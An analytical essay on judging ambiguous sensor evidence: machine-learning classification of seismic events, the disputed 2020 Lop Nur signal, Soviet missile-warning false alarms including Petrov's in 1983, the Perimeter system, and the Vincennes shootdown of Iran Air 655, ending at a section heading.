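Most seismic classifiers are used to keep quarry blasts out of earthquake catalogues. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination in the Pacific* (2025), Kharita, Denolle and colleagues compared several classifiers for Washington and Oregon, where a network of over 600 stations also records rockfalls and avalanches on volcanoes. They used about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events, which analysts had sorted over two decades. The four categories were earthquake, explosion, surface event (mostly rockfalls and avalanches) and noise.

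One approach was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The best version used 62 features based on the physics of the signal, such as how sharply it rises and which frequencies dominate, plus the hour, weekday and month. It did not use the P/S ratio, because nobody calculates one for surface events.

The other approach used neural networks that learned their own features. The networks that did best received spectrograms of 100 seconds of shaking in three directions: up and down, north and south, and east and west. Kharita and colleagues think the three directions helped because they carry information about the balance of P and S waves. One of these networks, QuakeXNet, has only about 70,000 adjustable numbers and can process a day of recordings in nine seconds.

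On a test with 2,000 recordings from each category, the best networks were 94% and 92% accurate, and the best random forest was 89% accurate. A similar network given the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram was 84% accurate and recognized 58% of surface events.

The networks most often confused surface events with explosions, particularly in recordings unlike those they had trained on. The network that scored 94% on recordings similar to its training data often labelled landslides and avalanches from elsewhere in the world as explosions, and it tended to label explosions recorded at close range as surface events. Adding training data from both groups improved its performance on the landslides from elsewhere, but it still performed poorly on the close-range explosions. QuakeXNet performed better on unfamiliar recordings, so Kharita and colleagues recommended it even though it had scored slightly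 lower on familiar ones.

They then tested the final QuakeXNet on a much larger set of events that it had not trained on, in closer to natural proportions. It labelled 87% of 33,719 earthquakes and 84% of 3,490 explosions correctly. But it mislabelled 4,528 earthquakes, most of them as explosions. At least 2,265 of its explosion labels were therefore wrong and about 2,930 were right, so if the catalogue is right, more than four in ten of the events it called explosions were something else. On the balanced test, at least 90% of its labels in each category had been correct. The results differ largely because the region has about ten earthquakes for every explosion.

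### Where the labels came from

All these figures measure accuracy against the analysts' labels, which may be wrong. The analysts labeled events as explosions if they resembled shallow quarry blasts or were close to known quarries. They could well have labeled a small natural earthquake under a quarry as an explosion, and a classifier that correctly called it an earthquake would then be marked wrong.

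To check the labels, Kharita and colleagues selected events that QuakeXNet classified differently from the catalogue at more than one station, with a probability above 90% for its own classification. They sent some of these events to experienced analysts.

| Label in the catalogue | Disputed events reviewed | What the analysts concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 17 | 5 were earthquakes and 4 were explosions; no unanimous verdict on the others |
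| Surface event | 22 | 8 were earthquakes and 4 more were probably shallow volcanic earthquakes |
| Earthquake | up to 50 | 9 were explosions, 5 were possibly deep volcanic events and the rest were earthquakes |

From these reviews, Kharita and colleagues estimate that between 0.2% and about 8% of the labels are wrong, depending on the category. The range is wide because they reviewed only the most suspicious cases. They would not have reviewed an event that the analysts and the network mislabeled in the same way.

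The random forest trained on such labels received the time of day as an input, and the hour ranked among its most important features because people usually blast in daylight. The hour is a reasonable clue in a region full of quarries, but it would be a poor clue to a secret nuclear test, since a government hiding a test can choose any hour, including the busiest one for mining.

QuakeXNet received neither the time nor the location of events, but it may have learned to recognize places anyway. Waves from a given quarry to a given station cross the same rock each time, so they arrive with a similar shape. Kharita and colleagues made sure that no single event appeared in both the training and the test data, but two blasts from the same quarry could still be split between them. Many of the disputed events that analysts confirmed as earthquakes were either very distant or close to known quarries.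 This pattern would be expected if the network had partly learned to recognize quarry districts. It would also be expected if shallow earthquakes simply resemble blasts, and the study's attribution maps do show P waves as the main evidence for explosions. Leaving whole quarries out of the training data, as He and colleagues left out whole fences, would be one way to test which explanation is right.

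Whether the network recognizes a blast or just a quarry may not matter much for routine cataloguing, but it matters a great deal when someone combines the label with other evidence. For example, analysts might label doubtful events near a test site as explosions because of their location. If a classifier trained on those labels then reports an explosion there, an official might take the location as confirmation. The official would be counting the location twice, much as two sensors shaken by the same wind can seem to confirm each other.

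### The signal of 22 June 2020

At 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, a station in Kazakhstan recorded a faint signal from the direction of Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site, about 720 kilometres away. The signal drew little public attention until 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

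His colleague Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that the signal had a magnitude of 2.75 and that there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". Yeaw declined to answer when Brumfiel asked whether the US had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the US to resume its own testing.

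The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna is the treaty's monitoring body. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) said that its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February it said that the stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Both events were far smaller, so it could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

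The two statements are compatible, because a network can record events too small for it to identify, but they leave different impressions. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organization did not mention the two events until 11 days later.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, examined the signal independently. It found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which fits an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good recording, and said it could neither confirm nor refute a test.

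Kitov looked for events that the standard catalogue had missed. He took 76 well-recorded past events from the region as templates and searched three days of data for similar waveforms. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, in an area of roughly 750 by 780 kilometres. Two-thirds fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry. The disputed signal falls within those hours too, but its timing would also fit a test carried out during an ordinary working day.

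His search shows that small events are common in the region, so a signal of this size is not unusual in itself. The search provides little evidence about the disputed signal, which he does not single out. The method finds events close to its templates, within several kilometres for nearby stations, and could easily miss a blast elsewhere. The 30 detections are automatic, and no analyst has reviewed them.

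The only event in the standard catalogue for that day came at 10:38 UTC, 80 minutes after the disputed signal. Kitov considers it too strong to be the alleged test. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez describe what is evidently the same event, which US records place about 200 kilometres from the test site. The catalogue Kitov used lists it at the surface, while the US record gives a depth of 10 kilometres. Depth would be a good way to rule out an explosion, but the recorded depths differ even for this event, which was more than ten times as strong as the disputed one.

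Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call this inconclusive, since China could have used another part of the site, or tested in those tunnels without leaving marks visible from above. The images were also taken three months apart, so neither would show anything that appeared and disappeared in between.

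*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German foreign policy institute SWP, makes the fullest later case for a test. SWP suggests the two events were a blast and, 12 seconds later, the collapse of the cavity around it. This would reconcile Yeaw's single explosion with the two events in Vienna's data. SWP says such a pair matches neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

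### What each side adds to the trace

To get from the recording to a secret nuclear test, one has to assume several things that the recording does not establish.

SWP places the source beneath the test site. The CTBTO's two sets of coordinates are about 59 kilometres apart and, by Osugi's calculation, more than 100 kilometres from the site. If these are accurate, they rule out the collapse theory, because the cavity left by a blast cannot collapse 59 kilometres away from it. But they are probably rough. An array estimates direction from the order in which the waves reach its sensors, and at 720 kilometres an error of five degrees moves the estimated source by about 63 kilometres. It estimates distance from the delay between P and S waves, and the S waves were weak. The collapse theory can be right only if the published coordinates are badly wrong, and coordinates that unreliable can't show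 that the source was at the test site either.

The US account also assumes that the P waves were strong because of the type of source, rather than the station's direction from a slipping fault or the rock the waves passed through. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and could still have a natural cause.

Even if the event were confirmed as an explosion, it might not be nuclear. The treaty permits chemical explosions, and seismic waves do not show whether an explosion was chemical or nuclear. Radioactive gas or particles would be evidence of a nuclear explosion, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting any.

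The estimated size depends mostly on how much muffling is assumed. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes with no cavity, SWP gives the State Department's figure as 10 tonnes, and Weitz, of the Hudson Institute, gives about 5 tonnes. The table shows NORSAR's range multiplied by the published reduction factors.

| Assumed setting | Reduction factor | Implied size of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Solid rock, no cavity | 1 | 3–15 tonnes |
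| Long tunnel | 5–10 | 15–150 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | up to 70 | up to 210–1,050 tonnes |

The same trace is therefore compatible with a yield of anywhere from 3 to about 1,000 tonnes. Sources also disagree about the rock. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as a salt lake well suited to decoupling, whereas Liang says that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock.

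SWP assumes that the explosion took place in a cavity, so it multiplies the 10-tonne estimate by 20 to 40 and gets 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that such a large explosion was probably nuclear, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But the main reason to assume a cavity is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without the cavity, the estimate is 10 tonnes, which chemical explosives can easily produce.

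China's denial also claims more than the seismic trace can show. The Chinese government presumably knows what it did that day, but it has published nothing that would let outsiders check. The lack of a recognized test in the CTBTO's data gives the denial little support, because the US alleges that China kept the explosion below the level the CTBTO can identify.

People can also agree about the signal and still disagree about the conclusion, because they start from different base rates. Bayes' theorem has a convenient form for this:

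odds of an explosion after seeing the signal = odds beforehand × (chance of such a signal from an explosion ÷ chance of such a signal from an earthquake)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of small explosions and 10% of small earthquakes would produce P waves this dominant at a single station. The signal then multiplies the odds of an explosion by nine. An analyst who thinks that one in 1,000 such events near Lop Nur is an explosion would raise the probability to 0.9%. Another, who has seen the new tunnels and expanded buildings and starts at one in ten, would raise it to 50%. To reach 99%, an analyst would have to start at about 92%, nearly convinced before looking at the signal. Secret intelligence might justify starting that high, but the claim would then rest mostly on the intelligence rather than the seismic trace.

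### "Cannot be determined" as an answer

The CTBTO could say that the event was real and its cause unknown. QuakeXNet has no equivalent label. It divides its probability among four categories and selects the most probable one, even for deep volcanic events that fit none of them.

It does not give that answer for every event. Its head, Robert Floyd, rejected social media claims that two events in Iran in late 2024 were nuclear tests, as the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported in April 2026. Larger events near Lop Nur can also be easier to judge. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waveforms of a magnitude 4.8 event were more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. Each unit of magnitude means a tenfold increase in ground motion, so that event shook the ground roughly 100 times as strongly as the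 one in 2020.

One drawback of an honest "cannot be determined" is that readers may take it for a no. Rodgers and Bermudez quote the CTBTO's first statement to support their view that the 10:38 event had nothing to do with the test site, and they report that their own search of seismic databases found no events there. But most such databases would omit a signal of magnitude 2.75, whatever its cause. Another drawback is that a government that knows the 500-tonne limit can plan its tests to stay under it and get the same answer every time.

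When distant seismometers can't show whether an event was an earthquake or an explosion, another kind of evidence is needed. Under the treaty, a state could demand clarification or request an inspection, and inspectors would then search the ground around the estimated source for radioactive traces and other signs of a test. The member states, not the CTBTO, would make the final judgment. But none of this is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States.

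## Nuclear attack warnings

An officer who sees signs of a missile attack has only minutes to assess them, because a missile fired from the United States reaches Russia in about half an hour. During the Cold War, both superpowers built early-warning systems to detect attacks within that time. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile later, when it rises over the horizon.

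### What the Soviet satellites looked for

The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), carried telescopes with infrared sensors. Rocket exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which emit infrared light most strongly at a few wavelengths. Forden, Podvig and Postol believe the sensors used a narrow band around either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb most sunlight at those wavelengths, so the Earth looks dark and a rocket plume stands out.

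The satellites also viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, from high above northern Europe. From this angle, a rising missile appears against black space, and the atmosphere absorbs much of the sunlight reflected off clouds before it reaches the sensor. The atmosphere also absorbs light from the missile's plume, hiding it until the missile is 10 to 15 kilometres up at a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, or 30 to 40 kilometres up at 4.3 micrometres. The designers gave up about the first minute of flight in exchange for fewer false alarms.

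*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that one Soviet early-warning satellite could watch the missile fields for only about six hours a day. Based on its list of launches, seven were working in September 1983, enough for at least two to watch at once for most of the day. The overlap was deliberate, because sunlight is less likely to blind two satellites in different positions at the same time.

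### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre south-west of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov said in later interviews that the computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest". He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

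Forden and colleagues worked out the position of Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch at that moment. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile field in Montana, pointed straight at the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight at the satellite like mirrors. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer would have reported one launch after another.

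Forden and colleagues call this a guess because it depends on whether there were high clouds over Montana. They find some support in the Soviet Union's decision the next year to station a satellite over the Atlantic, where it could view the same fields from another angle. If they are right, the five reported launches had a single cause, and the last four added almost no evidence of an attack beyond the first.

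General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, gave a slightly different cause in his memoir, reprinted in *Zona otvetstvennosti* (Pozdeev, 2019), a Russian book of recollections. He blamed software that was not ready for increased solar activity, a phrase that normally refers to disturbances on the sun itself rather than sunlight on clouds. In both explanations, a program misidentified the sun's effects as a rocket.

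### What rests on Petrov's word

Most of the public evidence about that night comes from conflicting recollections. Major General Nikolai Sobinov commanded Petrov's unit and reached the control centre after Petrov had made his report. His account is in the same book as Votintsev's.

| Question | Votintsev | Sobinov | Petrov's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | July 1983 | Night of 25–26 September | 26 September |
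| What did the computer report? | A mass launch | Launches of single missiles | Five launches |
| Did the alarm leave the control centre? | No, Petrov stopped it | Yes, and Petrov then reported it false | He called his superiors after two minutes |

The two generals agree with Petrov on the main point, that he correctly judged the alarm false. His reasons are known mostly from his own interviews. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian policy institute PIR Center, criticizes these for changing over time. For example, he sometimes said he was forbidden to use reports from the operators watching the satellite pictures, and sometimes that their failure to see a launch helped him decide. PIR Center also argues that analysing the situation was not his job. But Sobinov says Petrov analysed it and acted correctly under his instructions, and Forden and colleagues describe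 checking the satellites' warnings as his centre's task.

Petrov's best-known reason for judging the warning false was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He based this on his beliefs about American plans, not on anything the satellites measured. If a real attack would almost always involve hundreds of missiles, a report of five is good evidence of an error. The argument would have failed against a small opening strike meant to blind the radars before a larger one.

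The lack of radar confirmation is much weaker evidence against a real attack than it sounds. Soviet radars detected a missile only about 15 minutes before impact, roughly halfway through its 30-minute flight, so two minutes after a launch they would have shown nothing even if the attack was real. The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and could in principle have detected the launches almost at once. But Votintsev recalled that in tests these radars detected American launches reliably only in favourable conditions.

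Other sources give the most support to Petrov's distrust of the new system, which had gone on full duty only in 1982. Podvig describes years of software problems and satellite failures, and only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Votintsev also wrote that the system's performance left much to be desired. Unreliable software, unlike a failed satellite, can report missiles that don't exist, so an officer who knew about the software problems had reason to expect a higher false alarm rate than the computer's rating implied.

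### Whether the alarm could have started a war

In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian strategic nuclear forces, 2022), Podvig argues that Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Many accounts assume instead that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles as soon as it believed the warning. If the General Staff had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate. The alarm also went up the chain automatically, and at least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed it.

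Podvig is certain that one of the officers above Petrov would have recognized the error, though he also says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The second statement is easier to defend, because those officers would have had the same satellite data, plus a confirmation from the man closest to it, at a time when Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Even a preliminary command could have been dangerous if American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces getting ready.

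The defence minister appointed a commission of inquiry under General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff. Its deputy heads were Votintsev, whose forces operated the system, and Anatoly Savin, its chief designer, so both helped judge their own work. Votintsev recalled that the minister accepted the findings without questions, criticism or consequences for anyone. Podvig cites another account in which the minister had a "stern conversation" with the chief designer. Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him the scapegoat for flaws in a system that had been rushed into service.

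### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

Military planners try to avoid such errors by requiring two physically different kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone believes the warning, a rule they call dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat and light, while a radar detects radio waves reflected by solid objects. A sunlit cloud over Montana can look like a rocket plume in the satellite's data, but it won't produce a radar echo like that of a warhead approaching Russia.

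This takes time, and how much depends on where the missile comes from. The table uses estimates by Forden and colleagues for the 1980s and 1990s.

| Source of the attack | Warning from satellites | Warning from radar |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles in the United States | About 30 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Submarines in the Atlantic | None from the first Oko satellites | Under 10 minutes |
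| Submarines in the Pacific | None from the first Oko satellites | None |

Waiting for radar to confirm an attack from the American missile fields used up about half the available time. For missiles launched from submarines, there was often no second sensor to confirm the attack.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, which scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues found that its speed, height and distance from its discarded stage resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile. It was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A Trident exploding high on that route could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

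Forden and colleagues think the satellites reassured Russia's leaders by showing no launches from the American missile fields. But the satellites could not rule out other submarine-launched missiles, which may be why the leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

A second sensor also doesn't help when the error enters after the sensors have collected their data. On 9 November 1979, someone at the American command centre in Cheyenne Mountain mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack, and the computer displayed the attack as real. Officials discovered the mistake by checking the raw data from the warning satellites, which showed no launches. This check worked because the raw data reached them without passing through the computer that held the tape.

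A warning system can correctly detect a missile and still mistake it for an attack. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned list on GlobalSecurity.org, describes a Chinese missile test on 30 July 1978 aimed at a desert in China near the Soviet border. A Soviet radar tracked the missile, and the program reported an attack because its programmers, to save computer memory, had given it a simplified border that did not match the real one. The program corrected itself after 25 seconds. Another sensor would not have exposed the mistake, because it would only have confirmed that there was a missile.

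The list also shows that the sun can affect radars. In April 1980 a solar outburst caused a radar site near Riga to warn of strong interference, and in December 1982 solar noise set off warnings at Sevastopol and Balkhash at once. If sunlight on clouds caused the 1983 alarm, the radars should have been unaffected. If Votintsev was right that solar activity caused it, the same disturbance might have affected both kinds of sensor, in which case their errors would not have been fully independent.

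### Perimeter

Waiting for nuclear explosions avoids retaliating against a false alarm, but by then the people who would give the order may be dead. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even so. It entered service in January 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still operational. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, described its logic to the magazine *Wired*:

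1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. The system checks seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet territory. Other accounts add light sensors.
3. If it finds such signs, it checks whether its communication links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it assumes that officials who can order retaliation are alive, and it shuts down.
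4. If the links are dead, it gives the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.

Special rockets would then fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Accounts differ most on whether the system could launch without a human decision. In 1993 the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair told The New York Times that once the sensors detected an attack on Moscow and contact with the top commanders was lost, the system itself would signal the rockets. By 2007 he was calling it "semi-automatic". David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Cold War arms race, says that three duty officers in the bunker would have to decide whether to launch. He says Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and thought it crazy. In Yarynich's account, people also make the launch decision. One former Soviet official said in 1992 that the system could launch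 everything automatically, but another said in 1993 that the military had rejected the automatic design.

A human decision is a useful safeguard only if the officers have information that the machine lacks. Petrov could telephone his superiors, and they could wait for radar. Officers in a sealed bunker who have lost contact with the General Staff might have little except the sensor readings that activated the system. They could still refuse or wait, but they would have few ways to check whether the readings were misleading.

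### Silence as evidence

Every condition Perimeter is reported to check can have causes other than a nuclear attack. Earthquakes and large conventional explosions both shake the ground, and the explosions also produce a flash and a pressure wave. A reactor accident releases radioactivity. Communications can fail because of a cut cable, a power failure, jamming or a fire. Podvig reports that a fire at Serpukhov-15 in May 2001 cut off contact with all four of Russia's working Oko satellites.

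Requiring all the conditions together protects against a false result only if the conditions do not share a cause, as fence sensors do when the same wind shakes them. If each of four independent conditions had a 1% chance of occurring on a given day without an attack, the chance of all four occurring that day would be one in 100 million. But if a single accident that would satisfy all four has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each day, a false result is at least that likely, and adding a fifth sensor that the same accident would set off does not reduce the risk.

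Such accidents can satisfy several conditions at once. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a bright flash, a damaging pressure wave and a tremor, but no radioactivity. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, about 15 months after Perimeter entered service, and released a lot of radioactivity. The accident also left a nearby over-the-horizon radar inside the evacuated zone, and the military shut it down, according to Pozdeev.

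The hardest case is an accidental explosion of a nuclear warhead near Moscow, which could set off every sensor and destroy the links to the General Staff. The sensors would correctly indicate a nuclear explosion, but not who caused it or whether it was intentional.

Unlike a flash or a tremor, lost contact is evidence based on a message that does not arrive. Its strength depends on how often the links would fail without a strike. Suppose a strike on the leadership would cut them 90% of the time. If they fail on only 0.1% of ordinary days, losing contact multiplies the odds of a strike by 900. In a conventional war, damaged cables and jamming might make them fail on 30% of days, and losing contact would then only triple the odds. Officials would switch Perimeter on in a crisis, when the links are most likely to fail for other reasons and lost contact is therefore the weakest evidence of a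 strike.

Yarynich nevertheless thought that the system made accidental war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved real and the leadership died. That would remove much of the pressure to act on a satellite alarm alone. But a false alarm could also lead the leader to switch on a second system that could itself be wrong, so the argument works only if Perimeter's sensors are less prone to error than the satellites.

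### Warning systems since 2025

Russia may now be less able to check one kind of sensor against another. In December 2025, the blog archive of Podvig's website, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, reported that the satellite part of the country's warning system was "not in good shape", and a few days later that the satellites "may not be dead yet". Without working satellites, Russia would depend on radar, and a radar alarm like the one in 1995 would be harder to dismiss.

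China may be relying more on sensors to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. The US Defense Department said in December 2025 that China was moving toward launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands. Under that policy, a commander cannot wait for a nuclear explosion to confirm the attack.

Government statements about AI and nuclear weapons have dealt mainly with who controls a launch. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. Requiring human control of the launch does not settle how much a program may do before that decision, such as classifying infrared or radar readings as a missile attack. A leader with sole authority to launch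 could still know nothing about a reported attack except the program's label and the reliability rating it gave that label.

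## Two mistaken shootdowns by Aegis warships

A warship's crew may have even less time to judge a warning than officers who watch for nuclear missiles. Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles so the crew can follow many aircraft at once and fire on them within minutes. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet about to land on its aircraft carrier.

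### What Aegis does

The ship's SPY-1 radar detects objects, and a computer links each object's successive echoes into a numbered track. It is hard to identify the type of aircraft from these echoes. Radar operators on the Vincennes could not even tell how large an aircraft was, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

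Identification friend or foe (IFF) adds a radio exchange in which the ship sends a signal and a device on the aircraft automatically replies with a code in one of several modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, so a Mode II reply is good evidence that an aircraft is military. A Mode III reply does not rule out a military aircraft, because airliners and military aircraft both use that mode. Iranian military aircraft sometimes replied in Mode III and flew along airline routes.

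A data link shares tracks automatically with other ships and aircraft. On board, the crew sees the tracks as symbols on four screens, each 42 inches square. When an operator selects a track, a small readout on the console shows its course, speed, height and IFF code.

People decide what the object is. An operator can type a label of up to 24 characters, which appears beside the symbol on the large screens. A typed label such as "F-14" can therefore look like part of the radar picture. Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking US military officer, wrote in his review that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked.

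### The flight of 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 Iraq had mistakenly attacked another American ship, USS Stark. Commanders had since told captains they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them before firing. They had also warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport its air force shared with airlines.

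The Vincennes opened fire at 06:43 UTC on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the ship's helicopter. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The radar detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

At about 06:50 the identification supervisor reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and somebody typed "F-14" beside the track. The captain's air-defence adviser then told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

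When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held off firing at it because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. He was still directing the gun battle. A round had jammed in one of the ship's guns, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. Reports then came in that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. About three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was still climbing when two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles away.

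USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Two crew members thought it was a regular flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged it no threat, partly because of its path, its lack of radar emissions and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The evidence allowed a different conclusion from the one Rogers reached, although the captain of the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for him.

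### What the tapes held and what the crew believed

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, worked for the regional command responsible for the operation, and he had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage. But he had the Vincennes's data tapes, which Navy engineers rated as good as any they had worked with. Witnesses on the Sides also confirmed the climb and the civilian IFF code. The table compares the inquiry's evidence with what the Vincennes's crew believed.

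| Cue | What the evidence showed | What the crew believed | How the two came apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, for the whole flight | Mode II, code 1100, as used by Iranian F-14s | The supervisor probably picked up another aircraft's answer |
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent; several people remembered about 7,800 feet | An operator reported a descent that his own readout contradicted |
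| Speed | A gradual rise to about 385 knots | An attacker speeding up; the ship reported 445 knots | The airliner was gaining speed as it climbed; the inquiry did not explain the higher figure |
| Route | Inside a corridor 20 nautical miles wide, 3.4 from its centre | Off the usual route, moving into an attack position | Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centre, and a large screen drew the corridor as a single line |
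| Radio calls | No reply to nine warnings | A pilot ignoring the warnings | The pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency |
| Radar emissions | None detected | An F-14 with its radar off | The ships also failed to detect the weather radar that an Airbus carries, so the silence favoured neither aircraft |
| Timetable | A scheduled flight, 27 minutes late | No airliner due at that time | The crew had the timetable but did not match the late flight to it |

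The tapes establish what data the computer held, but they do not record what Rogers, his air-defence adviser and the ship's tactical action officer did at their displays, so they do not show what these three looked at.

Some of the cues also depended on one another. The crew broadcast five of the nine warnings on a military frequency, addressing an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14". Even if an airline pilot had heard these, he would have had no reason to think they were meant for him. The crew addressed the aircraft by the label they had given it, and the lack of an answer then counted as more evidence for that label. The other four warnings, one of them from the Sides, went out on the international distress frequency to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Fogarty found such calls ambiguous and recommended that crews read out the aircraft's IFF code, so that a pilot could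 recognize it as his own.

The inquiry also lists ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas for 3 July alone, and eight entries for F-14 patrols in the eight days before. As a rough base rate, these figures make an unidentified aircraft leaving the airport far more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The gun battle raised the chance of a fighter, since Iranian fighters had taken off during an earlier battle in April, but nobody can say by how much. Experience with radio challenges suggested the opposite of the base rate. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But crews challenged aircraft that already worried them, so these figures are a poor guide to what usually flew out of Bandar Abbas.

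### An answer from the wrong aircraft

The identification supervisor could see IFF answers in two ways. The main computer matched each answer to a track, and it never recorded a Mode II answer for the airliner. A separate indicator showed answers from a stretch of sky called the range gate. When he selected a track, the gate was set to the aircraft's position at that moment. It did not follow the aircraft afterward, so he had to move it by hand.

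The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved toward the ship on his screen, but the interrogation gate stayed near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied to the ship's interrogation signal in Mode II, and the supervisor would have seen its code while he still had the airliner selected.

An aircraft on the ground at that distance would normally be below the ship's horizon, but the weather that day created a duct, a layer of air that traps radio waves near the surface and carries them farther than usual. This explanation is only the most probable one, because nobody identified the aircraft that answered. It accounts for a code that appeared briefly on the indicator but never in the main computer. If it is right, the supervisor received a genuine signal and assigned it to the wrong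 track.

The crew had a chance to correct the mistake. The tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing track information to the officers in charge, recalled querying the aircraft's transponder again and receiving only a Mode III response, but he remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

Crowe doubted that the mistake mattered. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it much the same way. He also noted that the sensors gave no clear sign that it was *not* an F-14. His argument shows how much the starting category mattered. Under a rule that assumes an unknown aircraft is hostile, missing information counts against it, and an airliner whose pilot does not hear the calls has few ways to show that it is civilian.

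### A climb reported as a descent

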